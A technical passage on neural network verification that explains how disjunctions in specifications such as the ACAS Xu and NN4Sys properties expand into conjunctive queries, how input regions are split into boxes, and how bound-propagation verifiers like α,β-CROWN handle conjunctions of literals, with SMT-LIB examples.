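−1.25 < f(p, q) + 2p − q < 1.25.

A counterexample must make this expression at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, so Vehicle writes two queries. Marabou proved both in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Any limit on an absolute value produces an "or" in this way.

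Multiplying out an "if" also produces more disjuncts than necessary. Vehicle rewrites "if a then b else c" as "(a implies b) and (not a implies c)", which is the same as "(not a or b) and (a or c)". In a "there exists" property, this expands to four disjuncts, but "a and b" and "not a and c" are enough. One of the other two contains both a and "not a", so it can never be true. The other, "b and c", is redundant because whenever it holds, either "a and b" or "not a and c" also holds, depending on whether a is true.

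Users can predict which parts of a specification will multiply the number of queries. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* lists three: "if" statements, "and" inside a "for all", and "or" inside a "there exists". The "and" has this effect because negating a "for all" property turns the "and" inside it into an "or".

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2026) describes a newer version of the compiler that builds the expansion from the bottom up. The compiler represents each part of the formula as a list of queries. For an "or", it concatenates the two lists, so their lengths add. For an "and", it conjoins each query in one list with each query in the other, so the lengths multiply. After each of these operations, it also merges certain queries, which can shorten the list.

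Instead of writing out every combination in advance, Teuber and colleagues decompose formulas with a generalised form of DPLL(T), the search method behind most SMT solvers, and pass the resulting simpler queries to ordinary neural network verifiers. They generalised DPLL(T) because the classical version would be far too slow for this purpose.

### Forty-two queries for ten properties

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. They report only the total, but the adding and multiplying rules give a count for each property:

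| Property | Safe condition | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear of conflict scores below a threshold | 1 |
| 2 | clear of conflict does not have the highest score | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | 1 each |
| 5, 9 and 10 | one required advisory | 4 each |
| 6 | one required advisory, two input boxes | 8 |
| 7 | neither strong turn | 2 |
| 8 | either of two advisories | 16 |

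The nine properties other than property 8 add up to 26 queries, and property 8's 16 bring the total to 42. These counts are calculated, not taken from a published breakdown, so a different set could give the same total. The sample run in the Vehicle tutorial on ACAS Xu directly supports one of them, showing a single query for property 3. If the other counts are also right, the compiler did not prune property 8. Pruning it would have reduced the total to 29.

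In the tutorial, an advisory wins if its score is strictly lower than every other. If property 8 used the same definition, one of the 16 disjuncts would change. Negating the strict inequality gives >=, so the contradictory disjunct would become a tie between clear of conflict and weak left. Pruning would then leave four queries, and the extra one would be for ties between these two acceptable advisories. Writing the definition with <= would avoid the extra query.

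The compiler's merging step could reduce the count much further. If the same formula recovers the user's variables from the network's inputs in two queries, this step replaces them with one query that contains an "or". All the ACAS Xu queries use the same conversion between physical units and network inputs, so full merging would leave one query per property, ten in total. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows such queries, but many verifiers do not accept them. The total of 42 is consistent with the fully expanded form.

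Compilation took about 11 milliseconds per query, whereas Reluplex needed 11 hours for property 8. In a footnote, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey say they leave the exponential growth caused by disjunctions out of their analysis because solving an exponential number of queries would take far longer than generating them. They are right that solving takes most of the time, but they treat the number of queries as fixed. Thirteen of property 8's 16 queries are unnecessary, and a little more work in the compiler would remove them all before they reach the verifier.

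### Why fresh variables do not solve the problem

SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be true, have the reverse problem because they need an "and" of "or"s, called clauses. For example, multiplying out an "or" of ten pairs, "(A₁ and B₁) or (A₂ and B₂) or …", gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses, one for each way of picking A or B from every pair.

The standard remedy is the *Tseitin encoding*, which adds a new variable for each part of the formula. Here z₁ stands for the first pair, z₂ for the second, and so on. The new formula contains "if z₁ then A₁", "if z₁ then B₁", the same for the other pairs, and "z₁ or z₂ or … or z₁₀". It has 21 clauses and is satisfiable exactly when the original is. The full encoding also adds the reverse implications, which are unnecessary here.

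A VNN-LIB query cannot include z₁ because it may refer only to the inputs and outputs of the networks, whereas an SMT-LIB file can declare any number of extra variables. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey discuss this restriction because it also affects ordinary numerical variables. In their example, a user describes two quantities a₀ and a₁ and feeds a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ to the network as inputs x₀ and x₁. The compiler has to solve these equations and replace a₀ with (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ with (x₀ − x₁)/2.

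This method does not work for z₁ because no equation gives its value in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The only general way to eliminate z₁ is to write the formula once with z₁ true and once with it false, and join the two copies with "or". Doing this for every fresh variable brings back the expansion that the encoding was meant to avoid.

Even a format with fresh variables would not solve the problem for a verifier built on bound propagation, because the Tseitin encoding produces an "and" of "or"s, which is the form property 8 already has. A SAT or SMT solver can use this form because it searches through the alternatives itself. There is almost certainly no fast way to translate every formula into a short DNF, with or without fresh variables. Without a network, each disjunct of linear inequalities is easy to check, so such a translation would make SAT easy and prove P = NP, which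 few computer scientists believe.

### Checking the expansion without the network

An error in pruning is as dangerous as an error in negation, since a missing disjunct can turn a real violation into UNSAT. Fortunately, the expansion is a statement about the scores alone, so an ordinary SMT solver such as Z3 can check it. The following SMT-LIB file compares the original condition for property 8 with the three pruned disjuncts:

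```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const COC Real)
(declare-const WL Real)
(declare-const WR Real)
(declare-const SL Real)
(declare-const SR Real)

(define-fun original () Bool
  (and (or (> COC WL) (> COC WR) (> COC SL) (> COC SR))
       (or (> WL COC) (> WL WR) (> WL SL) (> WL SR))))

(define-fun expanded () Bool
  (or (and (> COC WR) (> WL WR))
      (and (> COC SL) (> WL SL))
      (and (> COC SR) (> WL SR))))

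(assert (distinct original expanded))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The assertion makes the solver search for five scores on which the two conditions disagree. The answer is `unsat`, so the conditions agree on every possible set of scores, including all those a network can produce. With five variables and no ReLUs, this is a very small problem for an SMT solver.

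If someone forgot the disjunct for strong right, the answer would be `sat`, and the solver could return an example such as 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Replacing every > with >= would also give `sat`, with a tie such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

A similar file can test whether a disjunct is redundant and can be pruned. It asserts the disjunct together with the negation of every other disjunct still on the list. If the solver returns `unsat`, the others cover the disjunct and it can be removed. This test catches the contradictory disjunct, the six that imply another, and the six that are covered only by a pair of others together. The tool must remove each redundant disjunct before it tests the next, because two disjuncts that cover the same counterexamples would otherwise both test as redundant.

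When a condition mixes inputs and outputs, as in the steering example, the file declares both as free variables. An `unsat` answer is still conclusive, but a `sat` answer may be a false alarm because the solver can pair an input with an output that the network would never return for it.

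## Splitting unions of input regions

A property can also have an "or" on its input side, so that one output condition has to hold in several regions. ACAS Xu property 6 is an example. It concerns a single network, the one for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and no time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the intruder is far away and not ahead, this network must advise clear of conflict. MathWorks gives the limits:

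| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| distance to the intruder | 12,000 to 62,000 feet |
| angle to the intruder | −π to −0.7 radians, or 0.7 to π radians |
| intruder's relative heading | −π to −π + 0.005 radians |
| aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

An angle of 0.7 radians is about 40 degrees, so the property leaves out a wedge of about 80 degrees in front of the aircraft. The remaining directions form one connected region that runs from the left side around the tail to the right side. The property needs an "or" because the network's angle input jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft. A single range from 0.7 to 2π − 0.7 would cover the same directions, but the network takes angles between −π and π, and its output at 4 radians may differ from its output at 4 − 2π, even though both describe the same direction.

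### One query per box, or one box around both

The requirement "if x is in the left box or the right box, then the network advises clear of conflict" is equivalent to two requirements, one for each box, so a verifier can check the boxes separately. Each box has four other advisories to rule out, which gives the eight conjunctive queries counted in the previous section. MathWorks proved the property.

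Each box needs its own proof, even though the two look like mirror images. A trained network may treat left and right differently, and the boxes aren't exact mirror images because both use the same narrow range of headings.

Another option is to verify the smallest single box that contains both. For property 6, this *enclosing box* allows every angle from −π to π and needs only four queries. If all four are UNSAT, the property holds, because the original boxes lie inside the enclosing box. If any query is SAT, the verifier has to check whether the counterexample lies in one of the original boxes. A counterexample in the gap between them doesn't show whether the property holds, and VNN-COMP's exact check of inputs would reject it.

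That is likely to happen here. The wedge is only 22% of the enclosing box, but contains head-on encounters. Two aircraft 12,000 feet apart, each flying towards the other at 1,200 feet per second, are five seconds from a collision. A good network would advise a turn, and the verifier would report that advice as a counterexample. MathWorks's summary of property 6 requires clear of conflict whenever the aircraft are more than 12,000 feet apart and doesn't mention the angle, so anyone who wrote the query from that summary would verify the enclosing box by accident.

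The enclosing box adds much more when the regions differ in several inputs. Take two squares, one with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the other with both between 2 and 3. The enclosing square has an area of 9, of which the two regions fill only 2. With five inputs instead of two, the regions would fill 2/243 of the enclosing box, or less than 1%. If two boxes touch or overlap in one input and have identical limits on all the others, the enclosing box adds nothing, so the verifier can merge them.

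### Covering a region that is not a box

Some input regions are not unions of boxes. Suppose a property applies when the intruder is no faster than the aircraft and both speeds are between 0 and 1,200 feet per second. On a plot of the two speeds, this region is a triangle, and its enclosing box is a square with twice the area.

A set of boxes that together contain the region is a *cover*. For the triangle, ten strips work well. In the first, both speeds are between 0 and 120. In the second, the aircraft's own speed is between 120 and 240 and the intruder's is between 0 and 240, and so on. The ten strips fill 55% of the square, and a hundred would fill 50.5%. Covering the same area as the ten strips with cells from a 10 × 10 grid would take 55 cells. The strips are longer than the cells, so the bounds on them may be looser, but branch and bound can split any strip whose bounds are too loose.

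Regular grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues use a grid for a network with only two inputs, latitude and longitude. The network replaces a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. They cut the input space into 100 × 100 cells, verify each one separately, and use the share of verified cells to estimate how often the network meets its requirement. The estimate is conservative because a single bad point makes the whole cell count as a failure. It also weights every cell equally, although real lookups are probably concentrated in a few places.

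### Testing a cover for gaps and overlaps

Overlapping boxes don't make a proof wrong, but the verifier checks the shared inputs twice. Gaps are more serious because they leave inputs unchecked. If someone typed 0.8 instead of 0.7 in property 6, all eight queries could be UNSAT even though the network gave the wrong advice at 0.75. Those results would be correct for the boxes but wouldn't prove the property.

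Rounding can open a gap too. If a file gives π as 3.14159, the angles between 3.14159 and π go unchecked. Rounding each limit outwards prevents this because the box can only grow. Strict inequalities also leave a gap where two boxes meet, because "x < 1" and "x > 1" both exclude x = 1.

With a single input, sorting the intervals by their lower limits is enough to find both gaps and overlaps. Each interval is compared with the highest upper limit among those before it, and there is a gap if it starts above that limit or an overlap if it starts below.

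With several inputs, two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap in every input. If no two boxes overlap and none extends outside the region, their volumes should add up to the volume of the region, and any shortfall is a gap. The overlap test has to come first because an overlap and a gap can cancel out in the total. For example, the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2 have a total length of 3, the same as the region from 0 to 3, but they miss everything above 2. The volume calculation has to leave out inputs with a fixed value, since their zero width would make every volume zero. The MathWorks program does this, which matters for property 4, where the intruder's heading is exactly 0.

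Volumes don't help when the cover extends beyond the region, as with the strips. An SMT solver can test such a cover directly by searching for a point that is in the region but in none of the boxes. This file tests three strips for the triangle:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const own Real)
(declare-const intruder Real)

(assert (and (<= 0 intruder) (<= intruder own) (<= own 1200)))

(assert (not (and (<= 0 own) (<= own 400)
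                  (<= 0 intruder) (<= intruder 400))))
(assert (not (and (<= 400 own) (<= own 800)
                  (<= 0 intruder) (<= intruder 800))))
(assert (not (and (<= 800 own) (<= own 1200)
                  (<= 0 intruder) (<= intruder 1200))))
(check-sat)
```

The answer is `unsat`, so there is no gap. If the second strip started at 401 instead of 400, the answer would be `sat`, with an own speed between 400 and 401.

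### Several boxes in one work queue

Splitting a union into boxes is very similar to input splitting in branch and bound. In both cases, the verifier has to prove the property on every piece, and a single counterexample in any piece disproves it. The main difference is that branch and bound creates its pieces by cutting a box in two, so they always cover the original box, while boxes supplied by a person may not cover the whole intended region.

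A verifier can therefore put all the boxes in its work queue at the start and run its usual search. The MathWorks program works this way. It loads one array of lower limits and one of upper limits, with an entry for each box, and adds all the boxes to a single queue. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take some boxes from the queue and calculate which advisory the network gives at the centre of each.
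2. Try to prove that the network gives the same advisory throughout the box.
3. If the proof succeeds, check whether the property allows that advisory. If it doesn't, the centre of the box is a counterexample.
4. If the proof fails, search the box for a counterexample. If there is none to be found, cut the box in two and put both halves back in the queue.

An empty queue means the property holds. The loop needs no special treatment for property 6, because it handles two starting boxes the same way as two halves of an earlier box. The program also plots how much of the total volume is still unproved. It calculates the total by adding the volumes of the starting boxes, so any overlap would be counted twice.

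Starting from the enclosing box instead would add work at the edges of the gap. Repeated halving cuts the range of angles at 0, ±π/2, ±π/4 and so on, but never at 0.7. One piece therefore always contains angles on both sides of that limit, and the verifier can prove the property for that piece only if the network's output is also "clear of conflict" slightly inside the gap. A tool could avoid this by trimming each piece to the original region, but that amounts to starting with the two boxes.

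A tool can also create an enclosing box when it reads the file, without the user noticing. Ladner and colleagues report that SobolBox, a VNN-COMP 2026 entry that searches for violations by sampling, uses the SMT solver Z3 to extract the input limits from the specification. If a tool extracts only the smallest and largest possible value of each input, it will treat property 6 as covering all angles from −π to π. About 22% of evenly spread samples would then fall in the gap between the two regions.

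### When each region has its own output condition

The MathWorks program stores the allowed advisories once for the whole run. This works for property 6, where both boxes have the same output condition, but other properties give each region its own condition. For those properties, a tool has to store each box's condition with it in the queue and copy that condition to both halves when it splits the box.

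The NN4Sys benchmark, which covers neural networks used inside computer systems, has specifications of this kind for a *learned index*. A database index takes a key, such as a customer number, and returns the position of the matching record on disk. A learned index uses a neural network to predict that position. He, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, require the prediction to be approximately right for every key, including keys that are not in the database. These matter because a user can ask for all records between two values that don't themselves occur. If K[i] and K[i+1] are neighbouring keys in sorted order, p[i] and p[i+1] are their true positions, and ε is the permitted error, the network F must satisfy

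if K[i] ≤ k ≤ K[i+1], then p[i] − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ p[i+1] + ε.

Each key has one such pair of intervals, so the whole database has about 150,000. The specifications that He and colleagues generated contain from one pair to hundreds of thousands. The 182 NN4Sys specifications in VNN-COMP 2026 include some for two other applications. Each pair is easy to verify because the network has only one input, but verification takes longer when there are more of them. In the results on the project's website, NN4SysBench, α,β-CROWN's average time on the smaller of two networks rises from about 3 seconds for the smallest of three specification sizes to about 73 seconds for the largest.

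Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, so there are no gaps between the lowest and highest keys. Keys outside that range have no condition. At K[i+1], the conditions of both neighbouring pairs apply, and together they require F to be within ε of the true position p[i+1]. The overlap therefore makes the requirement stricter, whereas under a single output condition it would only waste time.

### Why the pairs must stay together

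Take a learned index with two pairs. Keys from 0 to 1 must give positions from 0 to 10, and keys from 2 to 3 must give positions from 20 to 30. The network F(k) = 10k meets both requirements. The correct counterexample query keeps each key interval with its own violations:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X[0] 0) (<= X[0] 1) (< Y[0] 0))
  (and (>= X[0] 0) (<= X[0] 1) (> Y[0] 10))
  (and (>= X[0] 2) (<= X[0] 3) (< Y[0] 20))
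  (and (>= X[0] 2) (<= X[0] 3) (> Y[0] 30))))
```

Suppose someone instead writes one assertion for the keys (0 to 1 or 2 to 3) and another for the violations (below 0, above 10, below 20 or above 30). The solver can then pair any key with any violation. The key 0.5 gives position 5, which is correct, but 5 is below 20, so the solver returns SAT. Every network fails this version, because every number is above 10 or below 20.

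Requiring the output to be outside both position intervals is the opposite mistake. The solver would return UNSAT for a network that outputs 5 for every key, so the network would pass, because 5 is an acceptable position for some key, even though it is wrong for all keys from 2 to 3.

Crossing the pairs also creates far more queries. Each pair needs two conjunctive queries, one for a position that is too low and one for a position that is too high, so 150,000 pairs need 300,000 queries. Combining every key interval with every violation would require 45 billion queries.

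### Using fewer pairs

A tool can merge neighbouring pairs, but the merged output condition must imply all the original ones. Suppose ε is 100 and the tool merges the 50 pairs between the keys at positions 1,000 and 1,050. The strictest lower limit comes from the last pair and is 1,049 − 100 = 949. The strictest upper limit comes from the first pair and is 1,001 + 100 = 1,101. If F stays between 949 and 1,101 for all these keys, all 50 original conditions hold. An accurate index should pass easily, since the true positions are at least 51 away from both limits. Merging all the pairs this way would reduce 150,000 pairs to 3,000. If a merged query is SAT, the tool has to check the counterexample against the original pair. If the counterexample satisfies that pair's condition, the tool has to go back to smaller groups.

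Lin and colleagues suggest another way to use far fewer pairs, which is to require that F never decreases as the key increases and to check the error only at existing keys. For any key k between K[i] and K[i+1], this gives

p[i] − ε ≤ F(K[i]) ≤ F(k) ≤ F(K[i+1]) ≤ p[i+1] + ε,

which is the original requirement. Checking the existing keys only means running the network on each of them, so one property about increasing outputs replaces the long "or". That property is harder to verify because it compares the network's outputs for two different keys. Lin and colleagues handle such comparisons by joining two copies of the network into one, which doubles the number of inputs. The new requirement is also stricter than the original, so an index whose predictions dip slightly between two keys would fail it even if every prediction were within the permitted error.

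## Proving a single conjunctive query with linear bounds

Once a tool has split a property into conjunctive queries, the verifier can prove each query separately, but it cannot always treat the literals within a query that way. A counterexample must satisfy all the literals at the same input, so the verifier has to show that every input in the box violates at least one literal. The violated literal may differ from one part of the box to another.

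Write each literal as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where gᵢ is a linear expression of the network's outputs at the input x. Literal i fails wherever gᵢ(x) > 0, so the query is UNSAT exactly when

maxᵢ gᵢ(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

In ACAS Xu property 3, the literal y_COC ≤ y_WL gives the difference y_COC − y_WL, and the other three literals give similar differences. The query is UNSAT if, at every input, the largest of the four differences is positive, meaning that some other advisory scores lower than clear of conflict. Bound propagation can't bound this maximum in one step because a maximum of several linear expressions isn't linear.

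### One literal that fails everywhere

The method that needs the least computation is to compute a lower bound on each gᵢ separately over the whole box and stop if any of these bounds is positive. If y_COC − y_SL is positive throughout the box, strong left always scores lower than clear of conflict, so the other three literals don't need to be checked. This is enough even if the network's advisory is something other than strong left.

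Bounding every literal takes little extra computation. A verifier can multiply the network's last layer by a matrix with one row per literal and carry all the rows through the same backward pass. The ranges of the hidden neurons are the same for every row.

The method fails if no single literal fails everywhere. Let x run from 0 to 1, and let

g₁(x) = x − 0.4 and g₂(x) = 0.6 − x.

The literals are x ≤ 0.4 and x ≥ 0.6, and no number satisfies both. But g₁ is −0.4 at x = 0, and g₂ is −0.4 at x = 1. Both values are exact minima, so a tighter relaxation would not help.

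### Adding the literals before bounding

A stronger method combines the literals into one expression. The verifier picks weights λᵢ that are at least zero and add up to 1, and bounds the weighted sum

λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x).

At a counterexample every gᵢ(x) is zero or less, so the weighted sum is too. If the sum's lower bound over the box is positive, the box contains no counterexample. The weights must not be negative, because a negative weight would make a satisfied literal contribute a positive amount.

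With both weights at 1/2, the sum in the example is (x − 0.4 + 0.6 − x)/2 = 0.1, so the query is UNSAT. The verifier must form the sum before it calculates the bound. Averaging the two separate bounds would give −0.4 again, because each bound is attained at a different x.

For property 8, one of the three pruned queries has the literals y_COC > y_WR and y_WL > y_WR. They fail where y_WR − y_COC and y_WR − y_WL are zero or more, and the weighted sum of these differences is

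y_WR − (λ y_COC + (1 − λ) y_WL).

A positive bound means that, at every point in the box, weak right scores above a fixed weighted average of the two allowed advisories, and therefore above at least one of them. The proof can succeed on a box where the network switches between clear of conflict and weak left, even if neither one scores below weak right across the whole box.

The method also rules out the contradictory disjunct from property 8, y_COC > y_WL and y_WL > y_COC, on which a verifier that bounds each literal separately can split boxes forever. With equal weights, the two differences cancel and the sum is zero. Both literals are strict, so a counterexample would make the sum negative, and a lower bound of zero proves that none exists. A tool that requires a bound above zero would fail to rule out this disjunct.

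To find good weights, suppose that bound propagation has already produced a linear lower bound aᵢ·x + bᵢ for each gᵢ. Let m be the centre of the box and rⱼ half its width in input j. The lowest value of the weighted sum of these bounds is

Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·m + bᵢ) − Σⱼ rⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢⱼ|.

The formula takes the absolute value after adding the coefficients, so opposite slopes cancel. In the example, if λ is the weight on g₁, the formula becomes 0.1 − 0.5·|2λ − 1|. It gives −0.4 when all the weight is on one literal and is positive for any λ between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier can tune the weights by gradient ascent, as it tunes the slopes α of the ReLU relaxation.

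*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applies this formula to an attacker who wants one small change that, added to every image in a set, makes a classifier mislabel them all. Each image may have harmful changes of its own, in which case bounding the images separately can't rule out a shared one. A counterexample for two images must satisfy both "the first label is wrong" and "the second label is wrong", so the query is again an "and". The paper's tool, RACoon, tunes the weights and the slopes α together.

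They prove that the weighted sum is never worse than the best single literal, since putting all the weight on that literal gives the same bound. They also show that, for fixed linear bounds, if at every point of the box at least one of the bounds is zero or more, some choice of weights proves it. In tests on pairs of images with four classifiers, joint tuning succeeded every time and separate tuning never did. Tuning the slopes separately and then picking the best combination was not enough. On one network for handwritten digits, this raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, still short of the zero needed for a proof.

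It can also matter how early the verifier forms the sum. Replace x in the example by a neuron h = ReLU(x), and let x run from −1 to 1:

g₁(x) = h − 0.4 and g₂(x) = 0.6 − h.

If the verifier adds the expressions at the output, h cancels and the average is again 0.1. If it first bounds each expression in terms of the input, it replaces h with its lower line in g₁ and its upper line in g₂, so the h terms no longer cancel. The linear bounds are then αx − 0.4 and 0.1 − x/2, and even the best weights and slope give only −1/15. Adding at the output therefore gives a tighter bound here, but it requires a new backward pass for each choice of weights.

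### Letting different literals settle different pieces

Some queries need more than weights. Let x run from 0 to 2, and let

g₁(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1) and g₂(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(1 − x).

g₁ is 1 up to x = 1, and g₂ is 1 from x = 1 onwards, so at every x at least one literal fails by a wide margin. With weight λ on g₁ and 1 − λ on g₂, however, the weighted sum is 3λ − 2 at x = 0 and 1 − 3λ at x = 2. The first is positive only if λ is above 2/3, and the second only if λ is below 1/3. No λ satisfies both conditions, and the best lower bound the verifier can get is −1/2, at λ = 1/2. This calculation uses the true values of the functions, so a tighter relaxation can't fix the problem.

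One cut at x = 1 is enough. On the left piece, ReLU(x − 1) is off and g₁ is 1, and on the right piece, ReLU(1 − x) is off and g₂ is 1. Each piece therefore has a positive bound, but from a different literal. Any cut between x = 2/3 and x = 4/3 works, because g₁ stays positive up to x = 4/3 and g₂ is positive from x = 2/3.

This overlap is what makes branch and bound succeed. If the largest gᵢ stays above some positive margin throughout the box, then on a small enough piece the values barely change, the relaxation is tight, and one literal has a positive bound. If the margin is small, however, the verifier may need many pieces. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, with

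g₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 and g₂ = x₂ − x₁ + 0.1.

The average is 0.1, so a weighted sum proves the query without cuts. A verifier that bounds the literals separately has to cut the square into small pieces along the diagonal. If it halves the longer side each time, it needs 30 pieces, or 254 if the 0.1 in both expressions becomes 0.01. With more inputs, the diagonal becomes a surface, which takes many more pieces to cover. The verifier can combine the two methods by trying weighted sums on each piece before cutting it again.

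Branching on several literals also lets a verifier handle an input region that isn't a box. The previous section covered the region "the intruder is no faster than the aircraft" with strips. A verifier could instead start from the enclosing square and add the literal "intruder's speed − own speed ≤ 0" to the query. It could then immediately close any piece where the intruder is always faster, because the literal fails there, and would need bounds on the network's scores only for the remaining pieces.

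Li and colleagues recommend this approach for proving that a controller is stable. Such proofs concern the inputs where some function V is below a chosen level, and this region is rarely a box. A proof of the condition on the whole enclosing box would often fail even when the controller is stable. They therefore rewrite "if x is in the region, then the condition holds" as "x is outside the region, or the condition holds", which the verifier can check on the enclosing box.

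### What α,β-CROWN does with an "and"

For an "and" in the query, α,β-CROWN uses the rule described earlier for an "or" in the property, that one positive bound is enough to finish a piece. Li and colleagues start from the property rather than its negation and put it in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "or"s. Each "or" corresponds to one conjunctive query, and its alternatives are the ways the query's literals can fail.

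LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates*, which defines a file format for recording a finished α,β-CROWN run, gives the same rule. The file lists the pieces of the original box, with the lower bounds and thresholds for each. A piece counts as verified if at least one bound is above its threshold, and the file stores the position of such a bound. According to LeanDojo, α,β-CROWN's code uses the same test to remove verified pieces during input splitting.

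A completed proof is therefore a list of boxes with one failing literal for each. A reader can check that the boxes cover the original box and that the bound for each listed literal is above its threshold. α,β-CROWN computes the bounds, so this check would not detect an error in that computation.

Neither source mentions a weighted sum in this test. In the example with x − 0.4 and 0.6 − x, α,β-CROWN would need one cut, at x = 0.5, while a weighted sum needs none. The cut adds little work with one input, but the extra work could be much greater in networks with many inputs. However, bounding the literals separately is simple and fast on a graphics processor.

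### Using the literals as constraints

The methods so far use the literals only to test the final result. A verifier can also assume that a counterexample exists and work out where it would have to be. Let q(x) be any quantity in the network, such as an input or the value of a hidden neuron. At a counterexample every gᵢ(x) is zero or less, so for any multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0,

q(x) ≥ q(x) + γ₁g₁(x) + … + γₘgₘ(x).

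A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a lower bound on q at every counterexample. In the example on the box from 0 to 1, take q(x) = x with a multiplier of 1 on g₂ and 0 on g₁. The right-hand side is x + 0.6 − x = 0.6, so a counterexample would need x ≥ 0.6. Taking q(x) = −x with a multiplier of 1 on g₁ and 0 on g₂ gives x ≤ 0.4. No x satisfies both limits, so the query is UNSAT.

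In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) built these multipliers into bound propagation and added the resulting method, INVPROP, to α,β-CROWN. Setting q to zero turns the right-hand side into the weighted sum from above, apart from the scale of the weights. With other choices of q, the method narrows the ranges of the inputs and hidden neurons, which makes the ReLU relaxations tighter.

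With output constraints, the range of a neuron depends on the layers after it as well as those before it, so one sweep from input to output is no longer enough. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly, each time using the tightest ranges found so far. In one control problem, the repeated sweeps tightened the ranges of a hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the resulting input region by about four orders of magnitude.

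Kotha and colleagues mainly wanted to find all the states from which a controller could steer a system into an obstacle. On a standard benchmark for this problem, their method enclosed these states in a region over 2,500 times tighter than earlier work had, in less than half the time. It also proved more robustness properties than earlier tools on several benchmarks. Robustness queries usually have only one literal, so the multipliers can help even without an "and".

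The narrower ranges are valid only for counterexamples to the query whose literals produced them. A tool that reused them for another query on the same box could discard a real counterexample.

### Cutting away inputs that cannot be counterexamples

When a bound is negative, a verifier traditionally splits the whole piece in two and discards the linear function it has just calculated. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses that function to shrink the piece. If g₁(x) ≥ a·x + b on the piece, literal 1 fails wherever a·x + b > 0, so any counterexample must lie where a·x + b ≤ 0, and the verifier can drop the rest.

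This method can prove the example on the box from 0 to 2 without any cuts, even though no weights work there. On this box, the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is x/2, and the one for ReLU(1 − x) is (2 − x)/2. The linear bounds are therefore

g₁(x) ≥ 1 − 1.5x and g₂(x) ≥ 1.5x − 2.

The bound on g₁ is positive for x < 2/3 and the bound on g₂ is positive for x > 4/3, so only the values from 2/3 to 4/3 remain. On this shorter interval, the relaxation is tighter and the bounds become

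g₁(x) ≥ 2 − 1.5x and g₂(x) ≥ 1.5x − 1.

A counterexample would now need x ≥ 4/3 to satisfy literal 1 and x ≤ 2/3 to satisfy literal 2. No x satisfies both bounds, so the query is UNSAT.

With several inputs, the part that remains usually isn't a box. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a literal leaves only the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Zhou and colleagues have two ways to use this constraint:

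- *Relaxed clipping* replaces the triangle by the smallest box around it, in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. To find the new limit for one input, the verifier sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy.
- *Complete clipping* keeps the triangle and uses it to tighten the range of each hidden neuron with a multiplier.

For a neuron whose input is −x₁ − x₂, the lower limit is −2 on the original square, −1 on the smaller square and −0.5 on the triangle. With a single constraint, the verifier can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting a short list of candidate values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In tests, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations, and had similar accuracy.

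Relaxed clipping takes even less work because the verifier can evaluate its stored linear bounds on the smaller box instead of running bound propagation again. For a network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report that this update takes 0.3 seconds per piece, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. They also found it better to split a piece first and then clip each half, since the same constraint can remove different parts of each half.

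They tested the method on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input box. The relaxed version clips after cutting, and the complete version uses both kinds of clipping. The table gives the number of pieces and the total time for the problems each version proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
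| LSNC (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needs the fewest pieces, but it isn't always the fastest. On NN4Sys it took longer than no clipping, because the extra work on each piece outweighed the small further reduction in the number of pieces. The piece counts are also safer to compare than the times, which may come from different hardware, because the row without clipping has the symbol that the paper uses elsewhere for results from the 2024 competition report.

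On these benchmarks, clipping mostly made proofs faster and rarely made new ones possible. The number of proved ACAS Xu problems rose from 138 to 139, and the other two totals did not change. Clipping helped more on three hard control problems with a limit of three days each. α,β-CROWN could not prove any of them without it. For a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, relaxed clipping needed about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. When the region to verify was larger, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours. These are stability problems of the kind described above, so one literal restricts the state to the region and can remove much of the enclosing box.

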